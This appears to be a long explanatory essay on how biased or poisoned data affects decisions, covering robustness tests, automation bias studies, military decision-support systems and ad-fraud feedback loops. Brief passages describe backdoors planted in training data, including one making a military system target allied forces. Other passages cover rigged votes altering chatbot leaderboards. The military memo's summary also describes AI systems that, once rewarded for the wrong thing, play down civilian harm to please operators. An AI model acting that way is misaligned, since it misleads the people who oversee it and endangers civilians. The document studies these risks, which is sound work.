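| 4 times as much | 0.05 | 2% | 84% |
| 16 times as much | 0.025 | 0.003% | 98% |

More data makes the decision safer as long as the average estimate stays on the correct side of 1/2. If bias moves the average to the wrong side, more data makes the wrong decision almost certain. A large data set can therefore produce very consistent estimates and still be dangerous, because consistent estimates can be on either side of 1/2.

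Friedman tested this in simulations with nearest-neighbour methods, which estimate a case's probability from the outcomes of the most similar training cases. Each case had 20 characteristics, but only one mattered. The irrelevant ones meant that even the nearest neighbours were not very similar, so averaging their outcomes pulled every estimate towards the overall average. When Friedman increased the training set from 100 to 12,800 cases, the squared error of the probability estimates only halved, from 0.165 to 0.083, but the share of wrong classifications fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

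The classifications improved so much because half the cases belonged to each class. The overall average was 1/2, so the pull brought estimates closer to the threshold but not across it. Friedman then made one class three times as common as the other, which moved the average to 3/4. The pull now carried the estimates for many cases of the rarer class over the threshold, and 10.5% of classifications were still wrong with 12,800 training cases. Subtracting 1/4 from every estimate reduced this to 1.6%. The simulations involved no attacker, but they suggest that someone who floods a training set with one label could do damage by shifting the average, without targeting any specific case.

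The effect of poisoning also depends on whether the number of false records grows in proportion to the number of true ones. If a dishonest supplier provides 2% of all records, buying ten times as much data from the same mix of suppliers doesn't reduce the bias. But if the attacker can add only 100 records in total, a method that averages over similar cases will gradually dilute them as true records accumulate. The backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments were an exception.

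Friedman's formula covers only a choice between two options, and it uses the normal distribution as an approximation. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* objects that the result relates classification errors to the bias and variance of the probabilities, without defining bias and variance for the classifications themselves. This gap in the theory does not affect the practical lesson about which side of the threshold an estimate falls on.

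### Ranking options without knowing their value

Many decisions depend on what an action would change. A company choosing who gets a discount wants to know its causal effect, meaning the difference the discount makes to each customer, because some of the customers most likely to buy would do so at full price. In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021), Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that good decisions don't require accurate estimates of this effect. The company can misjudge the size of every effect and still send its discounts to the right people.

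Their argument applies even to confounded data, in which something other than the action explains part of the apparent effect. Suppose the company used to send discounts mainly to loyal customers, who buy more anyway. The records then exaggerate what the discounts achieved. If the exaggeration is about the same for everyone, the ranking of customers does not change. If it is greatest for the customers who respond most, it widens the estimated gaps between customers and makes the ranking more resistant to random error. But if it is greatest for people who would have bought at full price, the company will send its discounts to the wrong customers. Fernández-Loría and Provost therefore treat the direction of the bias as more important than its size. They accept that adding more data with the same confounding only brings the estimates closer to a wrong value, but that value may still support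 the right choice. Their field evidence comes from advertising, where a mistaken choice usually costs little.

Suppose a health agency can fund either a vaccination programme, with a true gain of $4 million, or a screening programme, with a true gain of $3 million. One rule is to choose the programme with the higher estimated gain. Another is to fund any programme whose estimated gain exceeds $5 million, the amount the agency could gain by spending the money elsewhere.

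| Corruption | Vaccination estimate | Screening estimate | Choose the higher | Fund if above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | Vaccination | Neither |
| 2 added to both | 6 | 5 | Vaccination | Vaccination |
| 1.5 added to screening only | 4 | 4.5 | Screening | Neither |

Adding $2 million to both estimates keeps vaccination ahead, so the agency still makes the right choice if it only compares the programmes. Under the $5 million rule, the same bias leads it to fund vaccination wrongly and lose $1 million compared with the alternative use. Adding $1.5 million to screening alone reverses the ranking, so the agency chooses wrongly if it only compares the programmes. But both estimates stay below $5 million, so under the $5 million rule it still correctly funds neither.

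Whether a decision survives biased data therefore depends on both the estimates and the decision rule. A ranking changes only when the difference between the two biases exceeds the gap between the true gains, which is 1 here. With a fixed threshold, the decision changes when the bias in a single estimate exceeds that estimate's margin, regardless of the other estimates. Many real decisions combine a ranking with a threshold, such as "fund the best three programmes, provided each is worth its cost". Fairness constraints can also make one person's outcome depend on the estimates for other people.

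*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) is more cautious and describes careful estimation of causal effects as a "safeguard" for the decisions that follow. The two papers differ partly in their decision rules. The review's basic rule is to act whenever the estimated effect is above zero. Because that threshold is fixed, an upward bias shared by all the estimates could lead someone to adopt a harmful treatment. The same bias would not change a ranking of treatments, but if all of them were harmful, the ranking would put the least harmful one first without revealing that it was harmful.

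In a commentary on Fernández-Loría and Provost's paper, Dean Eckles attributes much of the difference to how many purposes an estimate serves. Researchers usually want an estimate that many people can use for many things, while a decision-maker may need it only once. An agency with corrupted data might tolerate the shared bias of 2 because it only wants to compare two programmes. A year later, another department could use the same inflated estimates to set its budget, without knowing that they were only good enough for ranking the programmes.

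### An attacker can choose the bias

The main objection is that attackers choose their bias deliberately, and one who knows the decision rule can work out which estimate to change and by how much. In the agency's ranking, a shared error of $2 million does no harm, but an attacker who wants screening to win needs to add only slightly more than $1 million to one estimate. If the agency used the $5 million rule, the same attacker would have to add more than $2 million to get screening funded.

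This limits what an organisation can learn from its own experience. A hospital might find that years of faulty records changed almost none of its treatment decisions, but those errors were not aimed at the patients closest to the threshold for treatment or with the most to lose.

A wide margin between two options still gives some protection against poisoning. If vaccination were worth $40 million and screening $3 million, an attacker would have to bias the comparison by more than $37 million to make screening look better, and the result would probably look absurd to anyone who knew the programmes. Attackers can choose the direction of the bias, but their access to the data limits its size, so they can change the decision only if that access is enough to overcome the margin.

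For some simple models, a developer can determine exactly whether a decision would survive a given amount of bias in the training data. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022) presents a way to do this for linear regression when the bias is in the training labels. The method works because a prediction from ordinary linear regression is a weighted sum of those labels. Suppose three training labels have weights of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1 in the prediction for one applicant, and at most two of them are wrong, each by no more than 1. The prediction can then rise by at most 0.7, which happens when the label with weight 0.4 is raised by 1 and the label with weight −0.3 is lowered by 1. Errors within those limits can't change the decision if the applicant's score is 0.8 below the threshold, but they can if it is 0.6 below.

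The certificate covers only attacks within the limits it assumes, so it does not cover an attacker who changes three labels or changes one by 10. The calculation also depends on the exact formula for linear regression's predictions, and neural networks have no such formula.

### How few records can reverse a conclusion

When nobody knows what an attacker could change, a developer can check how many records a conclusion depends on. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, devised a test that looks for the smallest set of records whose removal would reverse a study's result. They were concerned with ordinary research problems rather than attacks. Surveys lose records, some people refuse to answer, and the population a policy affects always differs a little from the one researchers studied.

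Testing every set of four records in a data set of 400 would take more than 33 years at one second per analysis, because there are about a billion such sets. Broderick and colleagues instead give every record a weight of 1 and calculate its influence score, which is how quickly the result would change if that weight fell slightly. They rank the records by score, remove those that most support the conclusion, and rerun the analysis. If the conclusion reverses, they know for certain that removing those records overturns it. If it does not, removing a different set might still reverse it, because the scores are approximate.

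Broderick and colleagues show that the answer depends mainly on a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is how far the estimate has to move before the conclusion changes, which is the margin under another name. The noise measures how strongly individual records pull the estimate in different directions. By their approximation, removing a given share of the data can reverse the conclusion when:

signal ÷ noise ≤ shape

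The shape depends mostly on the share of data removed. Removing 1% of the data gives a shape of about 0.027 when the influence scores follow a normal distribution, and never more than 0.1.

The noise in this ratio does not shrink as the data set grows. Researchers normally judge whether a result could be chance by its standard error, which does shrink, because it is the noise divided by the square root of the number of records. In a study of a million people with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.02, the estimate is 20 standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the ratio is below 0.027, so removing the right 1% of people could still reverse the result. An attacker would have to interfere with 10,000 records to do this, which might be much harder than interfering with ten.

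Broderick and colleagues applied the test to well-known economic experiments. The figures below are the number of records they had to remove to reverse an effect's sign.

| Experiment and outcome | Records removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico, business profit | 1 | 0.01% |
| Medicaid in Oregon, days without health problems that limited activities | 73 | 0.33% |
| Medicaid in Oregon, people who rated their health as good or better | 275 | 1.18% |
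| Cash transfers in Mexico, spending by ineligible households | 30 | 0.70% |
| Cash transfers in Mexico, spending by poor households | 697 | 6.63% |

In the Mexican microcredit study of about 16,500 households, removing one household changed the estimated effect of small loans on profits from a loss of $4.55 every two weeks to a gain of $0.40. Removing 15 produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03. But the original estimate had a standard error of $5.88, so policymakers had little reason to believe that loans reduced profits. A government that based its policy on the sign of this estimate would have been relying on noise even if every record was correct.

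The results from Oregon are more worrying. The state had used a lottery to decide which low-income adults could apply for Medicaid, a public health insurance program. The original study found improvements on all seven health measures, most of them very unlikely to be due to chance. For six of the seven, removing less than 1% of the data was enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Removing 10 people out of more than 20,000 made the result for one measure statistically insignificant.

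In the cash-transfer experiment, the finding that payments raised spending in poor households held up when hundreds of records were removed. The finding that spending also rose among their ineligible neighbours lost statistical significance when three records were removed. The original researchers had already excluded the ineligible households with the highest spending to prevent outliers from dominating the result. Broderick and colleagues conclude that such cleaning does not guarantee robustness, because a conclusion can be fragile even without unusual records if the signal is weak compared with the noise.

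These results undermine any general claim that large data sets make decisions robust, but they also show that some conclusions survive a large loss of data. Broderick and colleagues suggest being more careful about applying results that fail the test to other populations, rather than throwing them out.

### What the test can say about poisoning

An attacker can do more than remove records. Broderick and colleagues point out that in ordinary linear regression, a single record with a sufficiently extreme false value can move the estimate as far as the attacker wants. A study could therefore pass the dropped-records test and still be vulnerable to one invented household with an enormous profit. Rejecting implausible values would catch the most obvious inventions, but the attacker could then spread the change over several ordinary-looking records.

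The test can also overstate vulnerability, because it searches all the data for the most damaging set, while a real attacker may not know which records those are or be able to reach them. Identifying them is becoming easier, however. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes a method that handles millions of records on a single processor thread, and warns that someone could use it to choose which records to add or remove. The paper recommends openness as the best response, since the weak points exist whether or not anyone measures them. An attacker would still need the data or similar data, so publishing a sensitive data set could help attackers as well as auditors.

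A developer can ask the same question about a single decision. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) suggests measuring a prediction's brittleness by the smallest number of training records whose removal would move it across a decision boundary. The hospital could use this measure to distinguish patients whose treatment depends on three old records from those whose treatment depends on three thousand. A doctor could then review the brittle cases, especially where a mistake could be fatal.

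Some influence is normal, because the test picks out the most influential records. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) worked out how large the maximum influence should be in ordinary data, so that researchers can recognise when it is excessive. In a data set of 20,800 law students, removing 77 records reversed the sign of an estimated difference for one racial group, but this was within the range expected from chance. In measurements of 1,295 sparrows, by contrast, a single bird had excessive influence. Removing it raised the estimated relationship between head size and leg length from almost zero (0.011) to clearly positive (0.219). Konrad and Kuschnig think someone may have swapped the bird's two measurements when entering the data.

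If they are right, the sparrow is an example of accidental corruption that hid a real relationship, and their test found it. An attacker could be harder to catch, because the 77 law students show that a set of records can reverse a result without having suspicious influence. A poisoner who tampered with records like these might change the conclusion without the test flagging anything. Normal influence is reassuring about data quality, but it does not make the decision robust.

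The same test can show when a ranking is too close to trust. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The site adds a constant to every model's score for display, which leaves the order unchanged, just as the shared bias of 2 did for the health agency. But removing two of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, someone had preferred an answer from a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, which uses carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

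Adding false votes can also change a ranking. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking. A swap between two nearly equal models hardly matters to someone who only wants a good chatbot. But a developer could lose a lot of money if a large customer buys whichever model is in first place without checking how small the lead is.

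## The view that the decision process determines the harm

Every large organisation keeps some false records, because patients change their medicines, families move house, clerks mistype numbers, and nobody has time to correct every file. Researchers who study how people use automated advice therefore care less about how an error got into the data than about what the organisation does with it. They ask whether reviewers consult another source, how much time reviewers have, who can stop an action, and whether anyone can reverse it afterwards.

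Suppose again that a clerk has filed another person's blood values under a new patient's name. If a nurse takes a fresh sample before giving the drug, the mistake delays treatment by a few minutes, but if staff give whatever the model recommends, it could kill the patient. Much of the view's appeal comes from real disasters in which nobody is known to have tampered with the data. Outdated records contributed to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and reportedly to the strike on the school in Minab. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued welfare debts based on averaged incomes, with little human review.

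A wrong decision does less harm if it is reversed quickly. If an agency wrongly stops a payment of $200 a week and restores it after four weeks, the claimant has gone without $800. If the appeal takes a year, the sum is $10,400, and the claimant may have lost a home by then. Some decisions, such as a bombing, cannot be reversed at all, whereas a doctor can adjust a dose after the next blood test.

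### Why checks fail together

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 1% of them, or 10, rest on false records. Two reviewers examine every recommendation, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, the expected number of bad recommendations that get past both is:

10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1

The organisation would have to go through ten such batches to expect one harmful action. But if the second reviewer reads the same database as the first and repeats every miss, the second check adds nothing:

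10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1

Most real checks fall somewhere in between. Let *r* be the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second repeats because they rely on the same source, and suppose the second still misses 10% of the rest. The number that gets through is then:

10 × 0.1 × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.1)

With *r* at one half, the result is 0.55, so the second check has lost half its value. Even that may be optimistic, because a reviewer who catches 90% of false records must have something to compare them with. If both reviewers see only the false record and it looks plausible, neither has a reason to object, and all 10 could get through. An independent check draws on a different source from the one under review, and a second reviewer's approval doesn't provide that by itself.

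Hospitals have tried for decades to have two people check the same thing. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), by Westbrook and colleagues, followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review that draws on this work, nurses can carry out more than 90% of the required double checks and still do only about 1% of them independently. In most, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

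Staff and time shortages explain part of this. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study that observed nurses on children's wards, describes the second check as "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for a familiar dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning is usually correct, but it also lets outdated records pass review.

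*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse compare the medicine with the original order before seeing the first nurse's result. This should catch mistakes in preparing the dose. But if the doctor ordered the wrong dose, both nurses could follow the instructions perfectly and approve it, unless one of them knew enough to question it.

Organisations also use one language model to check another, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

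The 60% cannot be used as the value of *r* because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. But it does mean agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when two models accept the same false claim, nothing alerts the person in charge. False text that reached the training data of several developers could produce this kind of shared error.

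### How often people accept wrong advice

A human reviewer may have an independent source and still not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds the participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

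People who knew the least about AI switched after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their measure counts both good and bad switches, so a higher rate does not by itself show worse judgement.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. Among trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences between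 the groups, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot prove it, and the two surveys took place three years apart. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This is a problem for the view, since a person who can stop a bad recommendation can also stop a good one. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

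Other experiments found much larger effects. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants a series of images, marked as containing enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds each. Participants then saw one image again without its mark, said which it had been, heard a robot's assessment and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could be wrong, and its assessments were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second.

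*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

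| Task | Participants | Correct without the bad advice | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone simulation, first experiment | 135 people | 72.1% | 53.8% |
| Drone simulation, second experiment | 423 people | 65.0% | 41.3% |
| Mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written cases, first-choice diagnosis | 44 doctors | 90.5% | 76.1% |

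The drone figures compare people's first answers with their final ones after the robot disagreed. The last row understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases contained no planted error. If the misled doctors did as well as the others on those three, they got only about 62% of the cases with planted errors right. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of them chose to consult ChatGPT.

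Whether participants could check the advice may matter more than who they were. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of an image they could no longer see. People seem to resist bad advice better when they have something to check it against, as the view predicts, but no experiment here varied that factor alone.

The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology,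 found an automation bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it drew participants closer to the AI's wrong answers. A reviewer's workload may also matter. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

Changing the process while the advice stays equally bad gives better evidence for the view. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors in which the advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light averaged ratings from three language models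 from other families, so it would probably work less well against a falsehood that all three had learned.

In all these experiments the researchers supplied the wrong advice themselves, without poisoning any system. The results show what people may do with a corrupted model's output, but not how easily an attacker could corrupt one. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. Likewise, findings about snap judgements of aircraft may not apply well to a supply plan that officers discuss for a week.

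### When a person approves the machine's recommendation

Military policy often relies on a human decision-maker as a safeguard. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that this safeguard is weaker than it appears. Such systems are software that processes large amounts of data and recommends actions to a person who decides. By the time an officer approves a strike, the system may already have chosen which targets to list, ranked them and estimated how many civilians are at risk. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover these systems.

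An adversary might cause some of the failures in the memo by poisoning the training data, feeding false sensor readings to the finished system or planting a backdoor that makes it target allied forces. Without such interference, a system rewarded for the wrong thing in training might still prefer targets that are easy to confirm over more valuable ones. It might also rely on existing doctrine against an enemy who fights in unfamiliar ways, play down civilian harm because operators like to hear that, or recommend needless escalation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say researchers have observed these technical failures in experiments, but the memo does not document one in a military operation.

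The rest of the list concerns people. Besides automation bias, operators may accept whatever fits their expectations, increasingly leave the reasoning to the software, and eventually lose the skill to do the assessment themselves. This loss would change the calculation for two checks, because a reviewer who misses 10% of errors this year might miss 30% after several years of approving recommendations. An officer working from a ranked list can also reject a false entry but may never learn of a real threat that bad data kept off the list. Kahn and colleagues' experiment did not test such omissions.

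The memo recommends naming one person accountable for each engagement, reviewing every AI-generated target at each stage, keeping readable logs and training the staff. It also recommends technical work against tampering. However, careful review takes time, and armies buy these systems largely to save time.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) described that pressure before the United States used such software extensively in its war against Iran. It advises commanders to ask what a system is for, whether its training data supports its conclusions and how its operators understand the output. One busy sensor can dominate the data, units with poor communications may be missing from it, and the enemy may be feeding false signals into it. Leaders who expect software to save time and staff may leave too little time and too few people to judge the result.

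Kahn and colleagues recommend that commanders set conditions for using a system and withdraw it when circumstances change, qualify its operators, keep recertifying whole units, appoint an AI safety officer and record incidents. All five recommendations concern people, not the technology. They add that procedures can cause harm by requiring staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed such a procedure would not be showing a personal bias, and more training for that operator would not fix the problem.

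### An attacker who studies the checks

Those who worry most about well-placed records have a serious objection. An attacker can find out which sources a reviewer will consult and corrupt all of them, whereas accidental errors are not aimed at those sources. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of corrupting each of two sources. If the attempts are independent, the chance of corrupting both is 4%. If one contractor supplies both sources, a single break-in may corrupt both, which would raise the chance to 20%.

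An attacker can also exploit the reviewers' habits. Dratsch and colleagues built trust by giving ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. A system with targeted poisoning would build trust in much the same way, since it is right in nearly every case. Officers are also likely to give less scrutiny to a false record that confirms what they already suspect, and frequent false alarms might lead staff to ignore real warnings.

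Defenders of the view can answer that some evidence is hard to corrupt in advance, such as a fresh blood sample or a phone call to the person concerned. Unpredictable checks also help. Suppose a reviewer picks one of five sources at random for each record, an attacker has corrupted two of them, and any clean source exposes the falsehood. A single false record has a 40% chance of getting through, but the chance that all ten of a series get through is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. Random checks are much better at stopping a long campaign than a single false record aimed at one very harmful decision.

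### Where the three views disagree

The disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence from real decisions could help to answer:

- Do errors cancel? Even without an attacker, the answer depends on how often a source is wrong mainly about the most valuable cases.
- Do people catch the errors that remain? Few of the experiments tested professionals with real consequences and several layers of approval.
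- What happens without review? If reviewers mostly approve what they see, removing them should change little. If they catch many errors, an automated system could repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone complained.
- Are technical defences enough? A defence might remove false records, limit their influence or warn that a decision is close to its threshold. It would have to work against both ordinary bias and an opponent who knows how it works, and it could not correct a decision rule that was wrong from the start.

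## Whether bad advertising data cancels out or misdirects money

Advertising is probably the easiest test for the view that many decisions can still be good when the data are biased. An advertiser makes millions of choices about who sees which advertisement. Most of them cost less than a cent, and the advertiser can correct a poor one the next day. Showing a man of 60 an advertisement meant for men of 30 harms nobody. Fernández-Loría and Provost took their field evidence from advertising.

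But the small choices usually depend on larger ones, such as how much to spend on each website and whether to repeat a campaign, and people may base both of those decisions on a single report. Errors that would cancel out across a million separate choices do not cancel out if they all bias that report in the same direction.

### How accurate purchased audiences are

An advertiser that wants to reach strangers can buy an audience from a data broker, a company that guesses people's age, sex and interests from the websites they visit. A broker might list someone who browses make-up sites as a woman, and someone who reads about retirement as an older person. Brokers keep their methods secret, so a buyer can't easily tell how many of the guesses are right.

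*How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) checked them in three field studies. In one, six ad-buying platforms ran a charity's campaign in Australia. They were told to reach men aged 25 to 54 and could choose their own data and websites. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, then estimated who had seen the advertisements. On average, 59% of the advertisements reached the right group, ranging from 40% to 72% across the platforms. If the advertisements had been shown at random, about 26.5% would have reached that group.

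The brokers' data did much worse without the platforms' software. The researchers compared the brokers' labels with what members of a survey panel had said about themselves. Only 24.4% of the people listed as men aged 25 to 54 fitted the description, which is slightly worse than chance. Shared devices may explain part of this. When brokers listed someone as male, they were right 37.2% of the time in households with children and 51.4% in households without. Labels for interests were more accurate. 87.4% of the people listed as interested in sport were, but so were 67% of Australians in general.

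Whether such errors waste money depends on what the targeting costs. The table combines the study's average prices with the 59% that the platforms achieved.

| | Display, targeted | Display, untargeted | Video, targeted | Video, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 advertisements | $4.20 | $1.67 | $18.90 | $11.98 |
| Number that reach men aged 25 to 54 | 590 | 265 | 590 | 265 |
| Cost of reaching one such man | 0.71 cents | 0.63 cents | 3.2 cents | 4.5 cents |

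Targeting with the same imperfect labels makes each man about 13% more expensive to reach with display advertisements, the banners that appear beside articles, but 29% cheaper to reach with video, because video advertisements are expensive and the data adds little to their price. At these prices, targeting saves money on display advertisements only if more than about 67% of them reach the right men, and two of the six platforms exceeded that threshold. For video the threshold is 42%, and five of the six exceeded it.

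An advertiser that mistakenly pays for targeted banners reaches about 11% fewer of the men it wants than it would by spending the same money on banners shown at random. The loss is modest for one campaign but could be considerable across an industry, since Neumann and colleagues cite an estimate that US companies spent $19.2 billion on outside targeting data and services. The calculation assigns no value to ads seen by people outside the target group, so it overstates the value of targeting for products that many kinds of people buy. The charity's campaign also ran in 2016, so its accuracy figures and prices may not hold for current systems.

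These errors affect some people more than others. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) used five more field tests and 15 brokers to study how socio-economic status affects the accuracy of profiles.

### What randomised trials reveal

A person who is the right target for an advertisement might have bought the product without seeing it. The most reliable way to measure whether the advertisement causes purchases is a randomised trial, in which the platform withholds it from a random group of eligible people. The difference in purchases between the groups is the effect of the advertising. Many advertisers avoid trials because they do not want to hide their advertisements from potential customers.

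The alternative is to compare people who saw the advertisement with people who did not. This comparison is confounded, as with the discounts for loyal customers, because platforms such as Facebook show advertisements to users who seem likely to respond.

Statisticians try to correct for this by comparing people who are otherwise alike. *Close Enough* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested two such methods on 663 Facebook campaigns that had included a randomised trial. The researchers set the control group aside, estimated each campaign's effect from the remaining users, and compared the estimate with the trial's result. One method, propensity score matching, compares users who were about equally likely to see the advertisement. The other, double machine learning, also predicts how likely each user was to buy. Both could use more than 5,000 characteristics of each user, more than advertisers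 normally have.

The table gives the median lift, meaning the percentage by which the advertising increased an outcome among the people who saw it.

| Stage of the purchase | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

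Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors to missing information about the auctions that decide who sees an advertisement. Platforms rarely store this information. The data contained about 7.9 billion observations, so a shortage of records does not explain the errors. They were smaller in campaigns aimed at new customers than in those aimed at people who had already shown an interest. They were also smaller where few people would have bought without the advertisement, since there were fewer purchases to credit to it by mistake.

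Whether an error of this size changes a decision depends on what the campaign cost. Suppose a campaign with a true lift of 5% is followed by 105 purchases. The advertising caused 5 of them, and the other 100 would have happened anyway. An estimated lift of 24% attributes about 20 purchases to the advertising. If each purchase earns the company $50, the campaign was worth $250 but appears to be worth about $1,000. Even with the biased estimate, the company would correctly call the campaign a success if it paid $200 and a failure if it paid $2,000. If it paid between $250 and about $1,000, the estimate would make a failure look like a success.

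The same three researchers later measured how often this happens. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) used 2,226 trials on Meta's platforms to examine last-click attribution, a common shortcut that credits a sale to the most recent advertisement if the buyer clicked on it within a set period, here seven days. Last-click attribution accounted for only 19% of the variation between campaigns in the true effect per dollar. Yet if a manager called a campaign successful when its effect per dollar exceeded a threshold, last-click attribution and the trial would lead to different verdicts for only 12–20% of campaigns, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

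This is good evidence for the tolerance view, and the researchers cite Fernández-Loría and Provost to support judging an estimate by the decisions it produces. But last-click attribution rarely rejected a campaign that worked and often approved one that did not, so a company that relied on it would tend to repeat campaigns that had failed. The disagreement rate, like accuracy, counts every case equally, so the share of money at risk would be much higher if the 12–20% included the largest budgets. The true rate of wrong decisions could be somewhat lower, because chance errors in the trials will account for some of the disagreements.

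A company can reduce these errors without running a trial of every campaign. The researchers trained a model to predict a trial's result from ordinary campaign data, including last-click figures. Judging campaigns by its predictions gave a different verdict from the trials in 8–12% of cases. The model was less accurate for advertisers missing from its training data, and the researchers caution against applying their figures to other platforms. Search advertising, for example, may behave differently because people who search for a product often already intend to buy it. The researchers cite a 2015 study by Blake and colleagues in which measuring search advertising without experiments led to badly misjudged spending.

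### How fake sales attract more money

In the trials, a person read the results and decided what to do. In much online advertising, software bids for each advertisement while the page loads, before a person can review the data. Google's version, Smart Bidding, uses conversion rates to help calculate its bids, according to Google's *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding* (2021). A conversion is whatever the advertiser counts as success, such as a purchase or a sign-up, and the conversion rate is the share of clicks that lead to one.

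Suppose an advertiser will pay up to $60 for a sign-up. On honest websites 2% of clicks lead to one, so a click there is worth $1.20. A fraudster opens another website, earns money from every click on its advertisements, and sends bots to click on them. The bots also fill in the advertiser's sign-up form after 5% of their clicks. The damage then grows in a loop:

1. The advertiser's tracking code records the fake sign-ups as conversions.
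2. The bidding software calculates that a click from the fraudster's site is worth $3.00 and raises its bids there.
3. The higher bids win more auctions on that site, which moves money away from honest ones.
4. The bots produce more clicks and more sign-ups, and the software treats these as confirmation that the site is valuable.

The table shows a simplified system that spends $10,000 a week and divides it among sources in proportion to their conversions the previous week. Every click costs $1, and the fraudster's site starts with a tenth of the budget.

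| Week | Spent on the fraudster's site | Recorded sign-ups | Real sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 230 | 180 |
| 2 | $2,174 | 265 | 157 |
| 3 | $4,098 | 323 | 118 |
| 4 | $6,345 | 390 | 73 |
| 5 | $8,127 | 444 | 37 |

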